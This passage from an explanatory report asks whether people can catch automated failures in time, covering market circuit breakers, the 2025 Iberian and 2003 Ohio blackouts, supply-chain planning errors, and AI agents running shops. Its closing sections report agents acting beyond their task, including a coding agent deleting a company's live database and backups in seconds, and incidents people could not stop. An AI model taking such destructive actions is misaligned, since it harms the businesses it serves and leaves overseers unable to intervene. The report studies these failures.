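Some exchanges delay orders on purpose. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update its own prices before fast traders can take advantage of old ones. The delay is too short for a person to intervene, since even a simple human reaction takes more than 500 times as long.

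None of these safeguards prevents most of the jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted. A 5 percent band does not stop a price from falling by 0.8 percent, or by 2.45 percent, the average that Golub and colleagues found. Henrichs and colleagues found 526 jumps among their 100 stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 on one day in January 2021, when a rush to buy shares that investors had bet heavily against disrupted the market. Without those 444, the 2021 total is still almost twice the 2014 total.

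Golub and colleagues suggested that regulators consider banning sweep orders. They also discussed protecting every price on each exchange, instead of only the best one. They thought this would be costly and complicated, and that traders might cancel the protected offers before other orders could reach them.

### Do trading halts help?

Most of the evidence for halts comes from comparing prices before and after them. In December 2018, as prices fell, CME paused trading in share index futures several times for ten seconds each. It still accepted orders that specified a price but rejected orders to trade at any price. CME said the pauses had prevented even larger falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). As in 2010, CME was judging its own safeguard, and nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

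The US also stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in ten days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Four halts during one crisis are not enough to show how well halts would work in a crash caused by software.

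Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it begins, and their sales can push the price to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved by 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7 percent. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule the next day, four days after it took effect.

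Chinese shares were already falling, so the magnet effect may not explain all of this. The two limits were also very close together, so people who still wanted to sell after the first halt had little time to do so. A pause of a few seconds probably gives traders less reason to rush, because they lose little by waiting.

Halting a market prevents further bad trades, but it is not completely safe for people who already hold risky positions, even when nobody panics. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre halted trading in many of CME's markets, Asianet Newsable reported. No trading program had gone wrong, but traders who wanted to reduce their risk in those markets had to wait or find another way.

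### What AI could change

Investigators can struggle to explain a sudden price swing even long afterwards. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (2022), officials later examined individual participants' trades and found no clear single cause. Anyone trying to stop the swing as it happened would have had much less information.

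AI could make diagnosis harder still if traders cannot explain why their own programs are buying or selling. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might in future take similar positions and react the same way to a shock. This would resemble the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, but the programs would not need to be especially fast. They could build up the same positions over weeks without triggering any firm's own limits, then all try to sell within minutes.

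## How much time does a power grid give its operators?

A power grid can't be paused while people look for a fault, as trading on a stock exchange can. Its lines store almost no energy, so power stations must constantly produce as much as customers use. If a large station fails, automatic equipment has to replace the lost power within seconds. Control room operators can help only with problems that take minutes or hours to develop.

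### How fast the frequency falls

Grids run on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. In Europe it completes 50 cycles a second, so its *frequency* is 50 hertz (Hz). The big generators in conventional power stations turn in step with the current. When customers draw more power than the stations feed in, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

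*Inertia* is the resistance of these heavy spinning machines to a change in speed. Engineers measure it by E, the energy stored in their rotation. If a grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, the frequency starts to fall at this rate:

rate of fall = f₀ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency. The 2 appears because rotational energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 2 percent of its energy slows by about 1 percent.

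Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy and loses a 1 GW power station. The shortfall drains 1 percent of the stored energy each second, so the frequency falls by about half a percent, or 0.25 Hz, each second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 4 seconds. At roughly that level, European grids start cutting off customers to save the rest of the system.

More inertia would not give a person time to respond. The same grid would have to store 7,500 GW·s, 75 times as much, for the fall to 49 Hz to take five minutes.

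### What acts before a person can

Grid operators therefore rely on several layers of response. The times below are typical of European practice.

| Layer | What sets it off | Time to full effect | Room for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Any imbalance | Immediate | None |
| Fast reserves | Frequency measured at each plant or battery | 1 to 30 seconds | None |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency falling to a set level | Under a second | None |
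| Automatic slower reserves | Signals from a control-centre computer | About 5 minutes | Only to watch |
| Manual reserves | An operator's instruction | About 12 minutes | Yes |
| Starting an idle gas plant | An operator's instruction | An hour or more | Yes, if the operator sees the need early |

Inertia slows the fall, but the frequency keeps dropping until fast reserves raise output to match demand. If the reserves build up steadily from zero over T seconds, the frequency falls by the initial rate times T/2. In the example, they would need to reach full output within 8 seconds to keep the frequency above 49 Hz.

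Reserves that take 30 seconds to build up would be too slow for that grid, but they can work on a much larger one. If a grid storing 1,500 GW·s lost 3 GW, its frequency would start to fall at 0.05 Hz per second and would drop by 0.75 Hz over those 30 seconds.

*Automatic load shedding* is the last resort. Relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls to set levels, so that the remaining power stations can supply everyone else. In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, a lightning strike led to the loss of several generators, and the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Relays cut off about a million customers, faster than any operator could have chosen which ones to disconnect, and the frequency was back to normal within about five minutes.

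Operators step in after the automatic layers have acted, to replace the reserves those layers used up. They also work beforehand, running the grid so that it could survive the sudden loss of any one component, a rule engineers call the *N-1 criterion*. They therefore do much of their thinking about a fault before it happens, which suits people better than reacting to it.

### Less inertia, faster batteries

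Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices that do not normally add inertia. As these sources replace conventional generators, the stored energy E shrinks and the frequency falls faster after a loss. Halving E in the example would double the rate of fall to 0.5 Hz per second, so the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 2 seconds and the reserves would have only 4 seconds to build up.

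*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts the inertia of the Spanish and Portuguese system in April 2025 at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds. The energy stored in the system's rotating machines could have replaced the full rated output of the generators for that long. If the peninsula had been cut off from neighbouring grids and suddenly lost a tenth of that output, the frequency would have fallen by about 1 Hz in the first second.

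Batteries can make up for much of this because their inverters respond in a fraction of a second. Great Britain already pays for a reserve that must reach full output within one second. If 1 GW of batteries started responding half a second after the loss in the example and reached full power half a second later, the frequency would fall by 0.19 Hz. With half the inertia, it would fall by about 0.38 Hz, which would still leave it well above 49 Hz. But batteries need spare charge when the fault happens, and they eventually run out, so slower reserves still have to take over.

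Spain had no large batteries connected to its transmission grid in April 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, adds that grid operators elsewhere have built batteries into automatic protection schemes. However, the Spanish grid's collapse that month did not begin with a frequency problem.

### What went wrong in Spain before 12:32

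On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, published the final report on 20 March 2026. The report's panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators, and its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

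The failure began with *voltage*, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. Operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

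At 12:03 the flow of power began to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second, and it continued to do so for nearly five minutes. Investigators traced the swing to equipment in southern Spain, probably the controls of a solar plant. A slower swing between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes.

Operators had an agreed procedure for such swings. They reconnected high-voltage lines, reduced exports to France and Portugal, and switched the direct-current link to France to a constant flow. Bialek counts 10 reconnected lines, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) gives 11. These measures calmed the swings but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

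The swings had pulled the voltage down, so the operators disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. When it began to climb at 12:22, they started to reconnect the reactors. According to ENTSO-E's press briefing on the investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), this helped stabilise the voltage until 12:32.

People could therefore still influence the voltage during this half hour, but only with measures that took minutes. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, also wanted more power stations that could control voltage automatically. The gas plant they chose in southern Spain needed an hour and a half to start and was due to be running at 14:00, according to the company's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). The operators were right that they needed more voltage control, but the plant would not have been running until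 almost 90 minutes after the collapse.

EPRI questions why the operators did not bring in hydroelectric plants, which grid operators elsewhere often use to reduce such swings. It also notes that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled for that day than for any earlier day in 2025. One plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. On this view, the grid's managers could have acted from the previous evening onward, much as Knight Capital had days to find its faulty installation.

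Both accounts call for some caution. Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct and reported nothing significant before noon. EPRI's review describes a morning of sustained voltage problems, but it was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain. In recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI, grid operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south. This suggests that the operators had noticed part of the problem, though it doesn't show whether they could have done anything about it.

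### The last minute and a half

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, most of them absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, so they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the lost absorption at about 100 megavars of reactive power. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, which further reduced the load on the lines.

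| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
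| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars. Losing them raised the voltage, so protection systems disconnected other plants, which raised the voltage further. The gap between disconnections shrank from about 19 seconds to fractions of a second. Lost generation roughly tripled in the first 20 seconds, so by the delay limit λτ < 1, a correction would have had to take effect within about 18 seconds. A moment later, the losses were growing so fast that an 18-second delay would have been far too long.

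Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but Spanish operators connected them by hand. ENTSO-E found that only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. The operators could not connect the rest in time because each manual switch took time to decide on and process. They had disconnected some of the idle reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

EPRI's figures give a rough idea of how fast the control room could work. During one busy ten-minute period that day, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, they could have made two changes between 12:32:00 and the Granada disconnection if they had understood the problem at once.

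The operators would also have been working with old information. EPRI says programs that check whether a grid could survive another fault typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, so a burst of switching can leave operators with an out-of-date analysis. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. pv magazine adds that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

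According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Even a perfectly alert operator would have had a negative time margin. Only equipment that adjusts automatically and continuously could have limited the voltage in that time.

When the cascade began, the voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the 435 kV limit set by Spanish rules. But the transformer's protection measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where it was probably too high because the transformer had not yet adjusted to the rise. Automatic adjustments of this kind typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. The panel also found that some plants' protection disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

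The exact order of events is less certain than a table timed to the second suggests. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that some clocks were not synchronised well enough and that some disconnections may be missing. Several plant owners had no recordings of why their equipment disconnected. These problems make the causes of individual disconnections uncertain, but they hardly affect the question of whether people could have responded.

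### Why load shedding did not save the grid

Once enough generation had disconnected, the frequency fell too. Spain's automatic protection disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz, and started to cut off other customers at 49 Hz. The protection worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. In this case power stations kept disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and cutting off customers raises the voltage by reducing the load on the lines.

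EPRI says that load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. Albustami and Taha note that overvoltages were already widespread before the shedding started, so it did not cause the cascade. Automatic protection can act fast enough and still fail if it responds to the wrong measurement.

The direct-current link to France was still on the constant setting that operators had chosen earlier to calm the swings, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW while Spain was running out of power. The setting had been reasonable half an hour earlier, but nobody had time to change it back.

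The panel's simulations did not support some commentators' claim that too little inertia caused the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that, even with much higher inertia, "the loss of system synchronism would not have been avoided". Red Eléctrica (2025) also reports that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. Red Eléctrica had an interest in saying so, but Bialek, an academic at Imperial College London, likewise concludes that inertia played no role.

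*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* distinguishes the voltage problems that started the failure from the frequency problems that drove its later stage. This description is fair, and inertia does affect how fast the later stage unfolds. But Red Eléctrica expected more inertia to slow the fall in frequency only slightly, and a slower fall would not have reconnected the power stations that the high voltage had disconnected.

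### Taking the switching out of people's hands

The panel recommended that grid operators make shunt reactors switch automatically. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, it also wanted:

- renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping it in a fixed proportion to their output
- Spain to keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, so that there is more room between normal operation and disconnection
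- operators to see in real time how much reactive power they have in reserve
- emergency protection to detect fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

Equipment that controls voltage automatically already exists. Albustami and Taha give typical response times of about a tenth of a second for electronic voltage controllers and a few tenths of a second for conventional generators. Inverters on wind and solar plants can respond about as quickly if their owners set them to control voltage. Portugal already required renewable plants to do this and, according to Bialek, had no voltage problems of its own before the blackout spread from Spain.

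Automatic reactors are common in other countries. EPRI reports that the French grid operator has automated about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. *Assessment of the N-1 voltage security of a future Nordic energy system* (2026) notes that some grids still switch this equipment by hand.

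Automatic reactors alone could plausibly have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and over 40 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was idle. However, reactors switch on and off in large steps, and Red Eléctrica argues that they cannot replace generators that adjust smoothly. Badly tuned controllers could also have kept switching reactors in and out as the voltage swung between 12:03 and 12:22. EPRI says designers have to choose the size and location of the equipment carefully to avoid this.

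Control rooms also have no tool for working out how much fast equipment is enough, as *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) points out. In it, Albustami and Taha propose one that calculates whether the next disturbance would trigger a plant's protection before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations, including a large test grid that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, the tool flagged every disturbance that quickly disconnected further plants. It has not yet been tested on a real grid with data missing for thousands of small generators, though it does identify plants whose data are too poor to be sure.

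The panel cannot enforce its recommendations. Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. In April 2026 its regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies over alleged rule breaches, Bialek reports, so who should have acted, and when, is still disputed.

### Ohio in 2003: an hour that nobody used

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 also cut power to about 50 million people, but its early stages developed far more slowly. It began in northern Ohio, on a grid run by FirstEnergy. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without warning. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

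At 15:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected. Two more did the same at 15:32 and 15:41, and each loss put more load on the remaining lines. At 16:06 another major line became overloaded and disconnected. The failure then spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes, much too fast for control rooms to coordinate a response.

The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated concluded that cutting off customers using 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no system that would have cut them off automatically when the voltage fell, so it depended on its operators, who had an hour from the loss of their first line.

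The operators spent about 40 minutes unaware that their grid was failing. Other companies telephoned to report problems, but the operators' screens showed nothing to confirm them. Computer staff knew that the servers running the alarms had failed and restarted them at 15:08, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. The organisation that oversaw the regional grid also missed the problem because it had trouble with its own monitoring software for much of the afternoon.

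By about 15:45 the operators had begun to realise how serious the situation was. They had some 20 minutes left to work out which lines they had lost, decide to black out part of a large city and cut the power, but they did not attempt this. In Spain, operators noticed the swings within minutes, but the final cascade was too fast for them to stop. The Ohio grid failed slowly enough for people to save it, but the operators took too long to notice the problem. A simple check that sounded an alert when the alarm software stopped could have warned FirstEnergy's operators 50 minutes before they lost the first of those lines.

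## Why can slow planning systems do damage before anyone notices?

Companies use planning software to decide what to buy, where to send it and how much to keep in stock. Its mistakes usually take days or weeks to do harm, but people can take even longer to find out about them, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did.

### From forecast to shelf

A planning program typically runs every night or every week. It forecasts sales of each product and proposes an order. The supplier ships the goods, a warehouse holds them until customers buy them, and the new sales figures go into the next forecast. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

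order = expected sales + reserve − stock in hand − stock already on order

A shop expects to sell 70 kettles before the order after this one could arrive, and it wants 20 in reserve. If it has 30 and is waiting for 25, it should order 35. If it forgets the 25 on their way, it will order 60.

A plan becomes harder to undo at each step. For an imaginary importer of kettles, the steps might look like this:

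| Step | Time before sale | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Program makes a forecast | 16 weeks | Nothing |
| Importer sends the order | 15 weeks | Little at first, most of the price once the factory has made the kettles |
| Ship sails | 7 weeks | The importer has to take the kettles or resell them |
| Lorry leaves for a shop | 1 day | A wasted trip |

The point of no return for a standard kettle may be when the ship sails, or there may be none if another shop will take the surplus. For a kettle printed with a customer's logo, it is when the factory starts printing.

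The plan is only a proposal until the importer sends the order. Holding it for a day so that a person can check it makes almost no difference when delivery takes 15 weeks. Logistics therefore often leaves time for human review, unlike share trading or the last seconds of a blackout. However, a large retailer's program may generate proposed orders for tens of thousands of products a night. Planners usually have time to check only the orders it flags as unusual, and many costly errors look ordinary.

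### A 5 percent error over one quarter

An imaginary wholesaler sells an average of 1,000 cases of soup a week, with a standard deviation of 100 cases. Orders take six weeks to arrive. At the start of a quarter, someone mistypes a setting in the program that forecasts sales and orders the forecast amount. The program begins to raise its forecast by 5 percent every four weeks, although sales are flat.

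| Weeks | Weekly order | Excess ordered | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,050 | 200 | 200 |
| 5–8 | 1,103 | 410 | 610 |
| 9–12 | 1,158 | 630 | 1,240 |

The first order is 50 cases too large, which is half the usual weekly variation in sales. A rule that flagged any order 20 percent above the previous month's would catch none of these orders, because each increase is only 5 percent. The loss is spread over 12 orders, none of them obviously wrong.

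After 12 weeks, staff count the stock and find about 405 cases too many. Only the orders from the first six weeks have arrived, and another 835 surplus cases are on their way. Chance typically moves the stock by about 350 cases over 12 weeks (100 × √12), so a surplus of 405 or more would occur in about one 12-week period in eight even without a fault. A manager could reasonably blame slow sales and wait for the next count. By then the program would have ordered nearly 4,600 cases too many.

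A running total of orders minus sales would reveal the error sooner, because it includes goods in transit. It would reach 610 cases by week 8, about twice what chance usually produces, and 1,240 cases by week 12, more than three times what chance usually produces.

Soup keeps, so the wholesaler could order less for a few weeks and lose little beyond storage costs. If the cases held calendars for a year that had already begun, most of the surplus would be waste.

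### The beer distribution game

People often overlook goods in transit even when their own records list them. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured this with a board game that the university had used for decades to teach management. He described the experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989.

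Four players run a beer supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar a week. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but the players are not allowed to talk to each other.

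Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees what they buy.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. He had discarded most of his four dozen games because of bookkeeping errors, and the discarded teams tended to do slightly worse. Even so, the remaining teams averaged $2,028 in costs, compared with $204 for a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information in a computer simulation.

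| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Average week of peak | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

This growth in the swings in orders, from the customer back to the factory, is called the *bullwhip effect*. When players ran out of stock, they ordered more. Nothing arrived for weeks, so they ordered again, and then everything came at once. Like the bather in the slow shower, they overshot because their corrections came late.

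Sterman estimated how much weight players gave to beer they had ordered but not yet received. The average was 0.34, where 1 is full weight. He compared ignoring these orders to sitting in a restaurant, still hungry, and ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes.

One factory player ordered about two thirds of the shortage each week, without subtracting any of the cases already on the way. The orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. A factory player in another game faced even larger orders from the distributor but counted everything in transit. This player cut orders before the backlog peaked, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

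The players knew that something was wrong, but few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. When asked afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse. Many said that better demand forecasts would have helped, and some said they did not believe the real figures when they saw them.

Sterman suspected that the trouble arises between companies because none can see what its competitors have ordered. He did not think that real managers forget what their own company has on order. US industrial output from 1947 to 1987 fits the pattern, with swings around the trend of about 6 percent for consumer goods and 10 percent for materials. But companies also have sensible reasons to order unevenly, such as filling a whole lorry or buying during a discount.

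Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the usual business reasons for the effect from the game and told all the players how demand was distributed. The effect persisted, so people's judgement must account for part of it. People may be able to learn better judgement, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with practice. But a manager whose orders take months to arrive gets much less practice than someone who can replay the game the same afternoon.

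### Nike's missing Air Jordans

Nike's experience shows how long a planning error can keep doing harm after its cause is gone. By most accounts, Nike began using new forecasting software from i2 Technologies in June 2000. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* reports that Asian factories soon received far too many orders for one shoe, the Air Garnett, while orders for Air Jordans got lost. After discovering the problem, Nike's staff began moving data between the forecasting and planning programs by hand, as often as weekly. Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000.

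By then, however, the factories already had the orders. On 19 December, Nike still expected its earnings to grow by a mid-teens percentage over the financial year, according to CNNMoney's *Nike warns on 3Q* (2000). It dropped that target on 26 February 2001, two days before the quarter ended. In its *Form 8-K* (2001), Nike cut its forecast for the quarter from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents, which works out at about $45 million less profit. It partly blamed shortages, surpluses and late deliveries caused by the new planning system.

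Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001) shows that US footwear revenue that quarter was 15 percent lower than a year earlier, though weaker demand also contributed. Nike was selling the surplus shoes at a discount and expected the disruption to affect revenue through November 2001. The software fault lasted about five months, and its effects were expected to last for a year after the repair.

Anyone watching Nike's total inventory would have had little warning, because a surplus of one shoe can offset a shortage of another. Its US inventory was worth $721.5 million at the end of February 2001, slightly less than the $736.5 million nine months earlier. Someone checking the proposed orders shoe by shoe could plausibly have caught both errors before the factories started work.

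The two companies disagreed about the cause. i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software. According to CIO, Nike called the software slow, buggy and hard to connect to its other systems, but also admitted that it had not trained its planners well enough. CIO also reports that Nike later described the damage as short-lived, which seems to conflict with Nike's own filing.

### Southwest's crews

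Airlines normally give pilots and cabin crew their schedules weeks ahead, which leaves time to check them. In a storm, the same planners may have to redo the schedules within hours.

A winter storm began to disrupt US flights around 21 December 2022. WPR reports that Southwest Airlines' problems got worse while other airlines, which had also cancelled thousands of flights, recovered. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation.

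Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told employees during the crisis that the airline had aircraft and crews available, but its software could not match them. Schedulers had to match them by hand. They would get close to a solution, then another disruption would force them to start again. If a plan takes ten hours to make and the situation changes every six, the plan will be out of date before anyone can use it.

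Unlike Nike, Southwest could see the damage at once, but it responded slowly because people could not work out a solution fast enough. The airline eventually flew only about a third of its normal schedule for several days, which gave schedulers fewer changes to handle and time to put crews back in place. It returned to nearly normal service on 30 December. Southwest estimated that the disruption cost it about $800 million before tax that quarter.

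In December 2023, the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest. The airline disputed many of the department's findings and pointed to the record cold and blizzards (Fortune, 2023). The penalty was for breaking consumer protection rules, for example by paying refunds late, so it does not show how much the crew software contributed to the collapse. But Southwest's later spending suggests that the airline saw a weakness there. By December 2025, it had invested more than $112.4 million in its operations control centre, including tools for getting aircraft and crews back in place (US Department of Transportation, 2025).

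### AI agents that order stock

AI companies have begun to let agents make inventory decisions, so far mostly in very small businesses. In spring 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, acted as its wholesaler and filled the shelves.

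The shop lost roughly a fifth of its starting value of about $1,000. Anthropic's *Project Vend* traces the steepest drop to a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent sold for less than it had paid. Customers soon noticed some of the mistakes. One pointed out that a 25 percent employee discount made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic employees. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

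The shop did better in its second phase, with newer Claude models and better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A person also checked every purchase. According to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most. But it changed many things during the trial, and staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the effect of each change is uncertain.

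Anthropic also added a second agent to manage the first. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large amount of onions, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan before it did any harm.

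In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By 11 May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on setup.

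Andon Labs thinks the agent repeated orders because it can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so records of earlier orders drop out. If so, the agent made much the same mistake as Sterman's players, but for a different reason. A list of outstanding orders that the agent had to read before each purchase might prevent the repeat orders.

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an AI agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and of a "Hall of Shame" shelf where staff displayed its strangest purchases. The baristas easily noticed such absurd orders when they unpacked them, but by then the money was spent. A 5 percent surplus of coffee would have been much harder to notice. Undoing the mistakes also took up other people's time. According to Random Chaos' *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the agent sent suppliers emails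 marked "EMERGENCY" to reverse its own orders.

Newer models have not yet shown that they can run a business at a profit without help. From 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five small online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human assistance. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money over that time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and made no sales. The trial is weak evidence about stock planning, because three days is too short for a slow ordering error to show up.

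## Do people notice and stop AI agents in time?

The AI agents that ran shops lost small sums over weeks, and people nearby could often see what was going wrong. Agents with access to databases, email accounts or computer networks can do more harm in less time. No central body records their actions to the millisecond, as exchanges do for share trades, so much of the evidence on whether people stop them comes from incidents that somebody chose to report.

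### What 695 incidents show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 such incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), using two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. They searched 3,754 records for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the news reports for each and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

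The study defines agents broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent made and acted on decisions by itself. They also sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern what happens after something goes wrong. An incident can count towards more than one kind.

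| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Somebody tried to step in or hand over to a person, and it failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody could properly undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |

People had no chance to intervene in 22 percent of high-autonomy incidents and in about 1 percent of the others. This difference follows partly from how autonomy is defined, since a person who takes part in every step usually sees a mistake before acting on it. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, when agents were more capable, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference.

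Undetected errors can spread widely. An agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds websites and apps, wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

These counts don't measure how often failures occur. Wang and colleagues warn that public databases probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from English-language news, and that failures caught inside a company rarely appear. They also excluded incidents without harm, so the study doesn't count cases where an operator stopped an agent in time and can't be used to estimate what share of faults people catch. The 152 undetected errors are almost certainly an undercount too, because an error enters a database only if someone eventually detects it.

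The researchers also checked 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the study is a better guide to how people fail to stop agents than to how often they fail.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

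PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in its test environment. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database and its recent backups. The deletion took about nine seconds.

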